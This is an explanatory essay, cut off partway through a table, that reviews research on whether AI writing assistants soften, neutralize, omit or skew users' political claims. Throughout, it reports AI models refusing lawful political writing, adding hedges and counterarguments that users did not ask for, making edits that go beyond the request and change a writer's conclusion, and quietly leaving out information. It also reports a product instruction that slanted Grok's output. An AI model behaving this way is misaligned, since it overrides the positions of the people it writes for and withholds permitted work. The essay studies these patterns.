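# Does AI writing assistance soften political expression?

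## What it means for an edit to soften a political claim

An AI writing assistant drafts, completes, rewrites or corrects text that a person will send or publish as their own. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the suggestion features in email programs and word processors. More than a billion people use large language models, the systems behind these tools, every week. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) identifies writing as the most common use. Some of that writing is political, such as letters to a councillor, comments on a proposed rule, op-eds and speeches. An assistant that tidies such a text may also change its claims. The question is whether assistants tend to weaken or remove contested claims, and whether many such edits together visibly change public debate.

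A human letters editor who dislikes strong language might soften a few hundred letters a year, while another editor sharpens a few hundred others. Across a country, much of this cancels out, but not all, because editors share training and house rules. One model's habits cancel much less because the same model edits millions of texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each edit moves a text 2 points toward the middle of a 100-point opinion scale, give or take a random 10. Nobody would notice the 2 points in a single letter. Over a million letters, the random part of the average shrinks to about a hundredth of a point (10 divided by the square root of a million), but the average shift toward the middle remains about 2 points.

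The evidence so far suggests that different companies' models mostly change writing in the same ways, so using several of them would probably not help much. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. All three shifted all 13 of his style markers, which covered things like contractions and pronouns, in the same direction. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the effect by 32% but did not change its direction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied political paragraphs in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, using Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. They found no two models that shifted any measured quality significantly in opposite directions. Writers could restore the variety by hand, but in that study they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of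 the time.

### One sentence, seven outcomes

Suppose a landlord writes, "This rent freeze is theft, and the city must repeal it!" and hands the sentence to an assistant.

| Outcome | What the landlord gets back |
|---|---|
| Calmer tone, claim intact | "The rent freeze wrongly takes money that belongs to landlords, and the city must repeal it." |
| Softening | "The rent freeze may be unfair to some landlords, and the city should consider repealing it." |
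| Neutralization | "Landlords call the rent freeze theft, tenants fear eviction without it, and the city must decide." |
| Omission | "The city must repeal the rent freeze." |
| Refusal | No edited sentence, because the assistant declines the request. |
| Strengthening | "This rent freeze is outright theft, and the city must repeal it today and pay back every cent." |
| Move to the other side | "The rent freeze is hard on landlords, but it keeps families housed, and the city should keep it." |

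A text's *stance* is the side it takes on a contested question: for, against or neither. The landlord is against the freeze. *Stance strength* is how far the position is from the middle, on either side, and *tone* is the emotional and social manner of the text, apart from what it claims. An editor would say that the calmer version changes only the tone. The landlord might answer that "theft" was the claim, and that "wrongly takes money" is a lawyer's version of it. Tone and content are hardest to separate where political language is strongest, and a researcher who classifies the milder wording as a change of style is assuming that the editor is right.

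*Softening* keeps the draft's political side but weakens its claim, here through "may", "some" and "consider". *Neutralization* changes the text so that it no longer takes a side. *Omission* deletes a contested claim. In the example, the edit drops the accusation of theft but keeps the demand for repeal at full strength, so the result looks firm to anyone who never saw the draft. *Refusal* means that the assistant declines a writing request. It produces no edit, so a study that only compares drafts with edits will miss it.

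*Directional drift*, the last row of the table, is a tendency of edits to move texts toward one particular side, whatever the writer's own side. A single edit can't establish it, because one edit that favors the tenants could be an accident. Softening the landlord's sentence also moves it toward the tenants, so his text alone can't show whether the assistant is softening or drifting. Submitting a mirror image can, such as a tenant's "Repealing the rent freeze is robbery, and the city must keep it!" If the assistant adds the same hedges to that sentence, it softens, but if it leaves the sentence intact or sharpens it, it drifts toward tenants.

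*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) represents a person's opinion as a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the AI as a function *f* that turns it into the opinion other people perceive, *f*(*x*). Without AI, *f*(*x*) = *x*. The following functions are illustrations. A softening assistant might be *f*(*x*) = 0.5 + 0.8(*x* − 0.5), which turns 0.9 into 0.82 and 0.1 into 0.18. Complete neutralization would be *f*(*x*) = 0.5 for everybody. Drift might be *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.05, except near the top of the scale. The softening function pulls opposed writers closer together, so it also causes *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of texts or expressed opinions across many writers. The drift function moves the average without changing the variety. Style can also homogenize while every stance stays the same, so a finding that AI-edited texts look alike does not establish whether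 they have softened.

### How much room each kind of help leaves

People use AI at every stage of writing, from planning to final review. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that AI can change both the form and the content of a text. How much it can change a claim depends a great deal on what the writer delegates to it.

Autocomplete suggests the next few words as a person types, so it can soften a claim before the person has written it, even though each suggestion is short and the writer can ignore it. If a landlord types "This rent freeze is" and accepts the suggestion "a complex issue", there is no earlier draft to compare with, and nobody can say what he would have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) classes autocomplete as active co-writing and treats it as a form of agenda-setting that influences what people think and write about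 as well as how they word it.

Grammar correction should leave no room for changing a claim. The landlord's sentence contains no grammatical error, so the right output is the same sentence. Older checkers applied fixed rules and mostly behaved this way, but current tools, as van Nuenen notes, can change phrasing and content. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a student essay that ended with "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit made the verdict firmer and attached a condition to it, but corrected no grammar. The models in this experiment also received an expert's comments on the draft, some about content, so the request was looser than "fix my grammar" alone.

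A writer who asks a model to "improve this" leaves it to decide what counts as better, which could be clearer, more polite or more persuasive. The form of the changes also matters. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared how people and models make heated arguments more suitable for a discussion. People tended to make self-contained changes that kept the meaning, while models often made many small, scattered changes that depended on one another and noticeably changed the meaning. A writer can reject a self-contained change and keep the rest, but it is harder to undo one hedge in a paragraph that the model has rebuilt around it, and I suspect few writers would try.

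Drafting from notes leaves the model the most room to soften a claim. If the landlord supplies only "rent freeze, theft, repeal", the model must invent the reasons, the degree of certainty and any concession to tenants. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) separates "AI editing" of a person's draft from "AI generation" of the first version. To keep editing from becoming generation, the researchers gave ChatGPT a hidden instruction not to write anything new.

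Röttger and colleagues measured these differences by having readers rate paragraphs on twenty 100-point scales, then comparing the ratings of each writer's own paragraph with those of the AI-assisted one. The average gap was 10.5 points when the model had seen only a number for how far the writer agreed with a proposition, and 10.2 when it had seen bullet points listing the writer's reasons. The gap fell by roughly half when the model had the writer's full paragraph, to 6.0 when asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. The scales include clarity and optimism, so these figures show how much a model can change the overall impression a text makes, only part of which concerns stance.

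### Four ways to measure the change

The oldest method uses a word list, in which researchers give words positive or negative scores, and averages those scores over a text. In an example from *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805. This measures *sentiment*, the positive or negative feeling in the words, which is part of tone. A text's sentiment can be the opposite of its stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but against Trump. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) labelled a set of tweets for both and found that knowing the sentiment helped a program identify the stance but was not enough by itself.

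A trained stance classifier is a program that learns from examples that people have labelled. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes the task as taking a text and a named target and returning one of three labels: in favor, against or none. The landlord is against the freeze and in favor of repeal, so the label depends on which target the researcher names. The softened sentence in the table still counts as "against", like the original, so a study that used only these labels would report no change. Detecting softening requires a continuous score. Griswold and colleagues tested several methods on such a scale, using tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and got the most accurate results from models tuned on hand-scored examples about the same target. Hand-scoring examples for each of a hundred political issues would be expensive.

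It is cheaper to use another language model as the judge. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort essays into for, against and neutral. Such a judge can handle any topic and answer questions about omission or hedging, but its answers can vary with the wording of the instructions. It may also have the same tendencies as the assistant it is judging and treat a hedge as ordinary good prose.

Human readers' judgments come closest to measuring what matters in public life, the impression a text leaves on other people, but they also depend on things other than the claim. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, paragraphs that seemed more confident also tended to seem more extreme (a correlation of 0.60). A polished, confident version of the landlord's sentence could therefore seem more radical than his angry one, even though the claim is the same.

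The neutralized sentence in the table shows how two of these methods can contradict each other. The landlord's original has one negative word, "theft", among eleven. The edit has three, "theft", "fear" and "eviction", among sixteen, so a simple word list would show that the share of negative language had doubled. A stance classifier would show that the landlord's opinion had vanished. Both results would be accurate, because the methods measure different things. For the calmer version, the word list would show less negative language and the classifier would show no change. In *CLEAR* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 model rewrote arguments and their average sentiment score fell from 13.2% to 11.4%, toward a more neutral tone, but the arguments may have kept every claim. Differences in method also help explain why one major study found more neutral essays while another found writers who seemed more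 opinionated.

Some researchers also check whether overall meaning has changed by turning each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content near each other. This check is not decisive, and two studies using the same family of embedding model reached different conclusions. Van Nuenen found similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between stories and their rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs, and concluded that the models had mainly changed style. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models' edits of argumentative essays with human revisions and concluded that the models had changed the meaning. Embeddings also detect lost stance poorly, because opposing sentences such as "the city must repeal it" and "the city must keep it" share a subject and nearly all their words.

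### Edits, published text and opinions

The easiest question to test is whether a single edit softens a claim, because a researcher can compare the draft with the edited version. Whether published political text as a whole has softened also depends on how many writers use assistants, which writers they are and what they ask for. If one letter in five passes through an assistant that moves it 10 points toward the middle, the average letter moves by 2 points, a shift that a change in the news could easily hide. Assistants may also bring in letters from people who would not otherwise have written, and those people may hold stronger or milder views than those who usually write.

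Writers can also soften their own claims without AI. A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back lawful expression because they expect trouble or disapproval. A landlord who fears his tenants' anger may delete the word "theft" from his letter to a newspaper, and the published letter will look just like one that an assistant softened.

Whether opinions then change is a separate question. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models people who repeatedly average their own starting opinion with their neighbors' opinions as perceived through the AI. The landlord can still believe that the freeze is theft while his readers take him for a moderate. They may then move toward the moderate view they think he holds, or they may ignore him. He may also reread the edited letter and come to agree with it, but comparing the letter before and after editing could not detect that change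 in his opinion.

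## Where caution in writing assistants comes from

A landlord whose assistant changes "theft" to "may be unfair" can't tell from the new sentence what caused the change. There are four likely causes. Human raters may have rewarded inoffensive text during the model's training. The developer may have trained the model to stay neutral when people ask for its opinion, and that training may also affect what it writes for other people. The company that built the product may have added its own instructions or filters. Or the landlord may have asked for something "professional", and the assistant softened the wording in response. Researchers have direct evidence that product instructions can change political slant, and some evidence that ratings made early models evasive. The explanations based on neutrality training and the user's own request rest mostly on inference.

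### Training on human ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Raters then compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model until its answers earn higher predicted scores. This process can discourage strong language even without a rule against it. If raters mark down an offensive paragraph more heavily than a dull one, dull paragraphs score better on average and the model produces more of them.

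*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's earlier models often evaded sensitive subjects with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Anthropic had trained those models on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a rater looking only for harm has no reason to mark down an evasive reply, which is completely harmless. For the new paper, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under that instruction, the harmlessness scores of a model trained the old way fell late in its training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Anthropic was able to change this with a new method, in which an AI judged harmlessness, and the resulting model was almost never evasive.

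The questions in that paper were provocative, including how to make anthrax. Nobody asked the models to edit a political letter, so it is an inference that models that answer evasively would also soften a writer's claims. Ratings could also have the opposite effect, because a rater who enjoys confident prose will reward a firmer claim. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues tended to find confident paragraphs more extreme.

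### Neutrality rules for the model's own voice

Many people would object to a chatbot that told them how to vote, so some developers train their models to avoid taking sides. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed". This approach makes sense when a user asks which party is better. But when a landlord asks for help with a letter arguing his position, the opinion is his. The model generates the words in both cases, and if training has not taught it to distinguish them, it may add the tenants' side to his letter as it would to its own answer.

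Some model behavior fits this account. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested five leading models on requests for one side of a political question. Depending on the model, 27% to 42% of the answers included hedges or counterarguments that the user hadn't asked for. The paper treats these additions as a developer's choice of style, and the figures can't show whether a neutrality rule caused them.

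For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten countries. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that tolerate criticism of their rulers, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about countries that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where those countries' laws against such criticism do not apply. It also switched off the cloud providers' content filters and told the models only to be helpful and follow instructions exactly, so the refusals probably came from the models' training. The figures include some limericks that the models wrote without any criticism, which the Board counted as refusals.

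Models cited neutrality in several refusals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping and described itself as "a helpful and neutral AI assistant". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers against Turkey's president and wrote in one reply that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A consistent rule of neutrality would have ruled out those flyers too, and the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable.

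The Board's other results also count against neutrality as the main cause. When it asked the same models for their own opinions of these leaders and governments, they refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. If a rule about the models' own opinions were causing them to refuse flyers and poems, they should have refused those about equally for both groups too. Instead, they refused more than twice as often for the restrictive countries. The Board could not determine why, but the cause seems to be specific to criticizing those governments and may lie in the training data. Neutrality rules may still explain the hedging in texts that models do agree to write.

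### Product instructions and filters

A company that builds a product on a language model usually puts its own instructions before the user's text, and the user may never see those instructions. The company can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or outputs. So the same model can behave differently in two products.

The best measurement of this comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which studies "Explain this post", a button on the social network X. The button has Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, add context to another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature using the instructions xAI publishes for it. They took posts about abortion from an older research collection and kept only those still online, with one per account, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok responds to each post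 with three one-sentence claims. The researchers ran all 78 posts five times, which produced 1,170 claims, and had GPT-5.4 label each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model that allowed for repeated claims about the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38). They also estimated that it was 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (95% interval 1 to 8).

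The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers removed one guideline at a time and repeated the test. The guideline with the largest effect began "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional. Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points (interval 11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 (interval 2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly widened either gap. The quoted words do not mention abortion, and a product team could easily have added them without expecting them to affect that subject.

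A different guideline, which began "Include only context, backstory", raised the share of neutral claims. This is closer to what might happen in an editing tool, where an instruction to "keep the text factual" could lead the model to remove a user's accusation. The X feature explains other people's posts and does not edit the user's own, and the audit covered only one topic and one model. Still, the audit shows that a single line of instructions can change the political slant of what a model writes. *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025) describes a cruder case, in which Grok began promoting the idea of a "white genocide" in South Africa, unprompted, after a change to its instructions.

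Filters are easier to detect, because they tend to produce error messages or the same reply word for word. A landlord whose letter triggers a filter will at least know that something went wrong. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used error messages and repeated replies to identify which refusals probably came from a filter and which the model had generated itself. Gemini refused more often with Google's default filters on than with most of them off, although the two tests also used different versions of the model.

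### Requests for a "professional" tone

The writer's request can also cause the softening. Suppose the landlord asks for a "more professional" letter, meaning only that he wants the spelling fixed and the exclamation mark removed. The model learned professional style from documents such as business letters and official reports, whose writers rarely accuse anyone of theft. It imitates their caution along with their grammar, so it puts "may be unfair" in the letter. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. A direct test would be to have a model edit the same drafts with and without the word "professional" in the request.

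The kind of text a user asks for appears to affect what a model will write. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each. All except DeepSeek's were more willing to set out an abstract argument than to write a social media post making the same kind of case. This suggests that formality alone does not make models cautious, since most were less willing to write in the more casual format.

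Greene and Shapiro found a similar pattern with four models. They generated 264 questions from news headlines and asked the models to argue both "yes" and "no", each as a direct answer and as a social media post. No model refused, but when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. GPT-4o switched sides about seven times as often in these posts as in direct answers. The program that labelled the posts was only 89% accurate, but it labelled 97% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's "no" posts as arguing "no", so labelling errors probably explain little of the 22%.

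Greene and Shapiro attribute the switches to the companies' design choices. Another possible explanation is that the model confused the two sides. Their prompt told it to find arguments for "no" and then turn them into a post that did not repeat the question, which makes the sides easy to mix up. Some of the positions were also very odd, such as the view that event organizers should not always prioritize safety. Few users would ask for a post defending that, and a landlord who asked for a letter against the rent freeze would surely notice if it argued in favor.

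### Hard and soft censorship

Noels and colleagues call an outright refusal *hard censorship* and the selective omission of important information *soft censorship*, whether or not anybody intended it. Omissions are harder to count than refusals. They asked 14 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and analyzed 156,486 responses.

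Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals. To find omissions, the researchers looked for accusations or achievements that at least 80% of the models mentioned, then checked which models had left them out. For 310 figures in one group of developed countries, at least that share of the models mentioned an accusation of a serious international crime. GPT-4o failed to mention such a crime for 9% of them. Refusals and omissions did not always occur together. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so counting only refusals would have understated its censorship.

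Because most of the models were Western, the 80% rule can make a Russian or Chinese model appear censored when it reflects a different view of events. Several models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers, which leave out more of everything. The models were describing people from scratch. The landlord can spot an omission more easily than a reader of those descriptions, because he can compare the assistant's version with his own draft and see whether the accusation of theft is still there.

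### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, examined which side models take when they comply. The researchers gave six models 107 policy proposals relevant to Sweden's 2026 election, such as an aviation tax, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters and opinion pieces. Each prompt came in a neutral version, one calling the proposal a good idea, and one calling it a bad idea. The 148,302 prompts produced 146,350 usable texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text as a refusal or graded it on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the researchers had not yet finished checking these labels against human judgments.

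With the neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Gemini did so on 43, Claude on 31, Mistral on 22, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favor of the proposal on 50 issues. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue, which may be due to the wording of the prompts. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already leans toward yes. If the other neutral prompts leaned the same way, OpenAI's model often gave both sides when the user seemed to want only one.

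Most of this caution disappeared when the prompt named a side. OpenAI's model argued for the proposal in 83% of texts when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it in 98% when the prompt called it a bad one. The other five models argued for it in 83% to 93% of texts and against it in 97% to 99% under the same conditions. The landlord's draft also names a side, but his request to "improve this" doesn't include an instruction to keep it. Only tests with real drafts can settle whether his request is more like the prompts that named a side or those that didn't.

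The university announced the study in October under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026). The headline refers to the models' distance from Sweden's parties, not to whether they write balanced text. A model that argues for both left-wing and right-wing proposals also ends up in the middle. Grok was the exception, with more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender. For instance, it supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged close to neutral.

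### Have refusals fallen?

Chatbots seem to refuse lawful political writing less often than they did in 2024. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* reported that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts, which asked for arguments and posts on contested subjects such as transgender athletes. When the group repeated the test in 2025, the figure was about 25%, according to an article published by FIRE, an American free-speech organization. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which gave models Wikipedia articles, found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for the newer GPT-5.

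Results are mixed. According to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*, the developer of SpeechMap, a public test of controversial prompts, found in 2025 that OpenAI's recent models had become less permissive on political subjects. Rates also depend heavily on the request, so figures from different tests can't be used to show a trend.

| Test | What the models had to write | Share refused |
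|---|---|---|
| The Future of Free Speech, 2024 | Arguments and posts on contested subjects | Over 40% |
| The same test in 2025, reported by FIRE | The same | About 25% |
| Noels and colleagues, 2025 | Descriptions of political figures | 3.3% |
| Oversight Board, March 2026 | Flyers and limericks criticizing rulers | 14% or 34%, depending on the country |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, 2026 | One side of a political question | 1% to 10%, depending on the model |
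| Bruinsma and colleagues, summer 2026 | Texts on Swedish policy proposals | 0.9% |

The low figures from 2026 are probably the best guide for a letter about rent control. Writing assistants are likely to be more cautious about a flyer against the king of Thailand.

A refusal could also depend on who seemed to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had imaginary users introduce themselves to GPT-3.5 before making a request. The model refused conservative requests 44% of the time when the user was a conservative and 76% when the user was a liberal. For liberal requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Even supporting a football team with conservative fans shifted the pattern. The researchers chose requests that the model refused only some of the time, so the gaps between users matter more than the refusal rates themselves.

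Later models have changed unevenly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that needless refusals triggered by a stated identity fell almost to zero in Meta's Llama 3 series and dropped in newer Qwen models, but rose in Google's Gemma 2. Its tasks included judging whether text was offensive, which is quite different from writing a political argument. The gap Li and colleagues found may have closed, but this study can't confirm that.

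A model can refuse less often without becoming less cautious. The Future of Free Speech counted an answer as accepted even if it added counterarguments, so a model could improve its score by hedging where it once refused. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the training method cut one model's refusals from 4% to zero, while the share of answers with unrequested opposing views rose slightly, from 39% to 43%. A refusal might even be better for the landlord, because it leaves his sentence as he wrote it, whereas he could publish a hedge without noticing it.

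### Legal and commercial reasons

Some governments require caution by law. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) describes China's rules for generative AI, which require respect for "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. The effect of European law is more disputed. The Future of Free Speech argues that two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, could encourage self-censorship. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the same laws probably do not stop an assistant from nudging a user's text toward one side. Both could be right, in which case a company would have reason to avoid producing unlawful text but little reason to avoid weakening a lawful opinion.

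American companies have stronger protection, but they still face political pressure. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covered official complaints in 2025 about what chatbots say about the president. Two constitutional experts told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. They cited a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group. Winning such a case still takes money and time, and a company can avoid the dispute by making its model blander.

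Companies have similar commercial reasons for caution. One model may power both a bank's customer service and a novelist's writing app, as the Oversight Board points out, and the bank has little use for a model that writes fierce political prose. Embarrassing examples also spread quickly. In 2023 critics accused OpenAI of bias because ChatGPT would reportedly write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement of the Swedish study, Moa Johansson, a researcher on the study, inferred from the results that most of the companies "seem to strive for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". xAI, by contrast, says it aims to "maximize" users' control.

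Refusals are also bad for business, because a customer who asks for a letter and gets a lecture may try another product. Google has worked to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and OpenAI has introduced a training method meant to replace many outright refusals with safe answers. Hedged writing is an obvious compromise for a company that wants to avoid both refusals and controversy, because the customer gets a finished text and critics get little to quote. No company has described softening users' opinions as a goal, but these incentives could lead to it without anyone choosing it.

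## Tests in which models rewrite people's political texts

Researchers can test what an assistant does to a political text by giving it something a person wrote without AI and comparing the two versions. Four main studies have done this, using tweets, student essays, online stories and other human writing. No writer accepts or rejects the edits in these tests, so the results show what a model offers, not what people would publish. The findings on emotion seem to conflict, since rewritten tweets became calmer while rewritten essays gained emotional words. In the most detailed test of stance, models mostly moved posts toward one side of an issue rather than toward the middle.

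### Calmer tweets, more emotional essays

In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the rephrased tweets scored closer to neutral with every model and every instruction the researchers tried, including an instruction to preserve the original sentiment. Amazon product reviews showed a similar effect. Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, which covers an early version of the study, identifies the scoring tool as VADER, a sentiment word list that also treats capital letters and exclamation marks as extra emphasis.

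Turner quotes Eshghi in *How Gen AI Changes the Sentiment of What we Write* as saying that negative tweets moved further toward neutral than positive ones. An uneven shift like this changes the average sentiment as well as the spread. Suppose half of all tweets score −0.6 and half score +0.6, so the average is 0. If rephrasing moves them to −0.3 and +0.5, the average rises to +0.1, and a researcher would conclude that people had become more cheerful about the climate. Wang and colleagues used rephrased tweets to repeat earlier studies of public feeling about climate change and got notably different results.

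ScienceBlog gives no figure for the size of the shift, and with 50,000 tweets even a change too small for readers to notice would be statistically significant. Some of the shift could also come from the scoring method. A tweet can get an extreme score partly because its author happened to choose words that VADER scores as strong, and almost any rewording, even by a person, would remove some of those words. But ordinary rewording would also push some mild tweets toward the extremes, leaving the overall spread about the same. Eshghi told Turner that the spread shrank, which suggests that the models did calm the language.

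The researchers proposed two corrections: a statistical model that estimates a tweet's original sentiment from the rephrased version, and extra training that teaches the assistant to keep more of the emotion. The statistical model could help someone who wants the average mood of many tweets and knows which ones an AI has rephrased. It is much less useful for a single tweet, because if a furious tweet and a mildly annoyed one come out in the same words, the model will give both the same estimate. Only the extra training would help the landlord, because his readers see the edited letter and not an estimate of how angry he was.

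Models also use calmer language when they write new text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude continue or reply to climate discussions from Twitter and Reddit. All four weakened negative emotions, often replacing them with neutral or positive ones.

Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, as possible newspaper op-eds for or against self-driving cars. The researchers then counted emotional words, using a list of words that people associate with feelings such as anger, fear and trust. When the models made general revisions, positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent and negative words 24% to 38% more frequent. When students revised their own essays, the figures typically changed by less than 5%. Each student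 had received an expert's comments on the draft. When the researchers withheld these comments from the models, the edits became even more emotional, and most people who use an assistant have no such comments to give it.

The two results are compatible because VADER weighs positive words against negative ones, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted each kind separately. Suppose a draft contains 6 positive and 8 negative words, and an edited version of the same length contains 9 and 10. Positive words rise by 50% and negative words by 25%, but the balance moves from −2 to −1, closer to neutral. The emotion list also doesn't measure how strong a word is. If the assistant changes "theft" to "unfair" in the landlord's letter and adds "hardship" and "risk", the letter contains more emotional words but less anger.

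The starting texts probably matter too, because a rewrite can remove more emotion from an angry tweet than from a student essay about traffic safety. A model that rewrites everything in the same warm but formal style would make the tweets calmer and the essays warmer. Scoring both collections with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the texts and how much from the counting method.

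### Edits that go beyond the request

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined how closely the models followed their instructions. They asked for five kinds of help: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion and expansion. The students had already revised their essays by hand in response to the expert's comments. Their revisions are an unusually good comparison because they show what a person did with the same draft and advice, though some students may have ignored the advice.

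The students kept most of their vocabulary. The researchers scored how much the vocabulary of each revision differed from the original's, with 0 meaning that both texts used the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the models, averaged 0.48 in general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when the researchers asked for only the necessary corrections, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

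Removing first-person pronouns can weaken an argument without changing which side it takes. A landlord who writes "I haven't been able to fix my roof since the freeze" is giving evidence he can vouch for. If a model changes this to "Maintenance has become difficult for many owners", the claim is broader and no one is vouching for it.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits frequently changed an essay's conclusion, even when they were grammar edits, but they give examples rather than a count, so the frequency is less certain. The grammar edit in which Claude Haiku removed a student's "perhaps" also reversed the student's reasoning. The student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. In the edited version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, yet America was still not ready for the cars. In another essay, the student listed four objections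 before siding with the technology. GPT-5 mini replaced the list with a brief remark that the technology was imperfect and called deployment "the responsible course". Gemini, asked to expand an enthusiastic paragraph about Google's research, added that the cars had "a complex dual potential".

These edits reverse a reason, strengthen a claim and add balance, so together they show no single tendency. The evidence for a shared tendency comes from embeddings, which place similar texts near each other. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models moved the essays further, all in roughly the same direction, into a region where no human essay lay. The shifts were largest when a model completed or expanded an essay, but minimal edits and grammar edits also produced them.

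Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the shared direction as support for self-driving cars. The direction could also reflect the formal, impersonal style that all three models write in, because embeddings capture style as well as opinion. Labelling each essay as for, against or neutral before and after editing would help distinguish these explanations.

### Toward the middle or toward one side

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* contains the most detailed test of stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models human-written text on 13 contested topics. For six topics, they asked the models to improve tweets, polish them or make them more engaging. For eight topics, they asked the models to write social media posts based on single-sentence arguments. Abortion was in both groups. Every prompt included an instruction to keep the user's "voice and meaning". Eight of the models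 have downloadable weights, and most of those are small. The ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) and defined bias as the score after editing minus the score before. Suppose the topic is the rent freeze, the landlord's post scores 0.2 and a tenant's post scores 0.8. An assistant could change them in several ways:

| What the assistant does | Landlord's post | Tenant's post | Average bias |
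|---|---|---|---|
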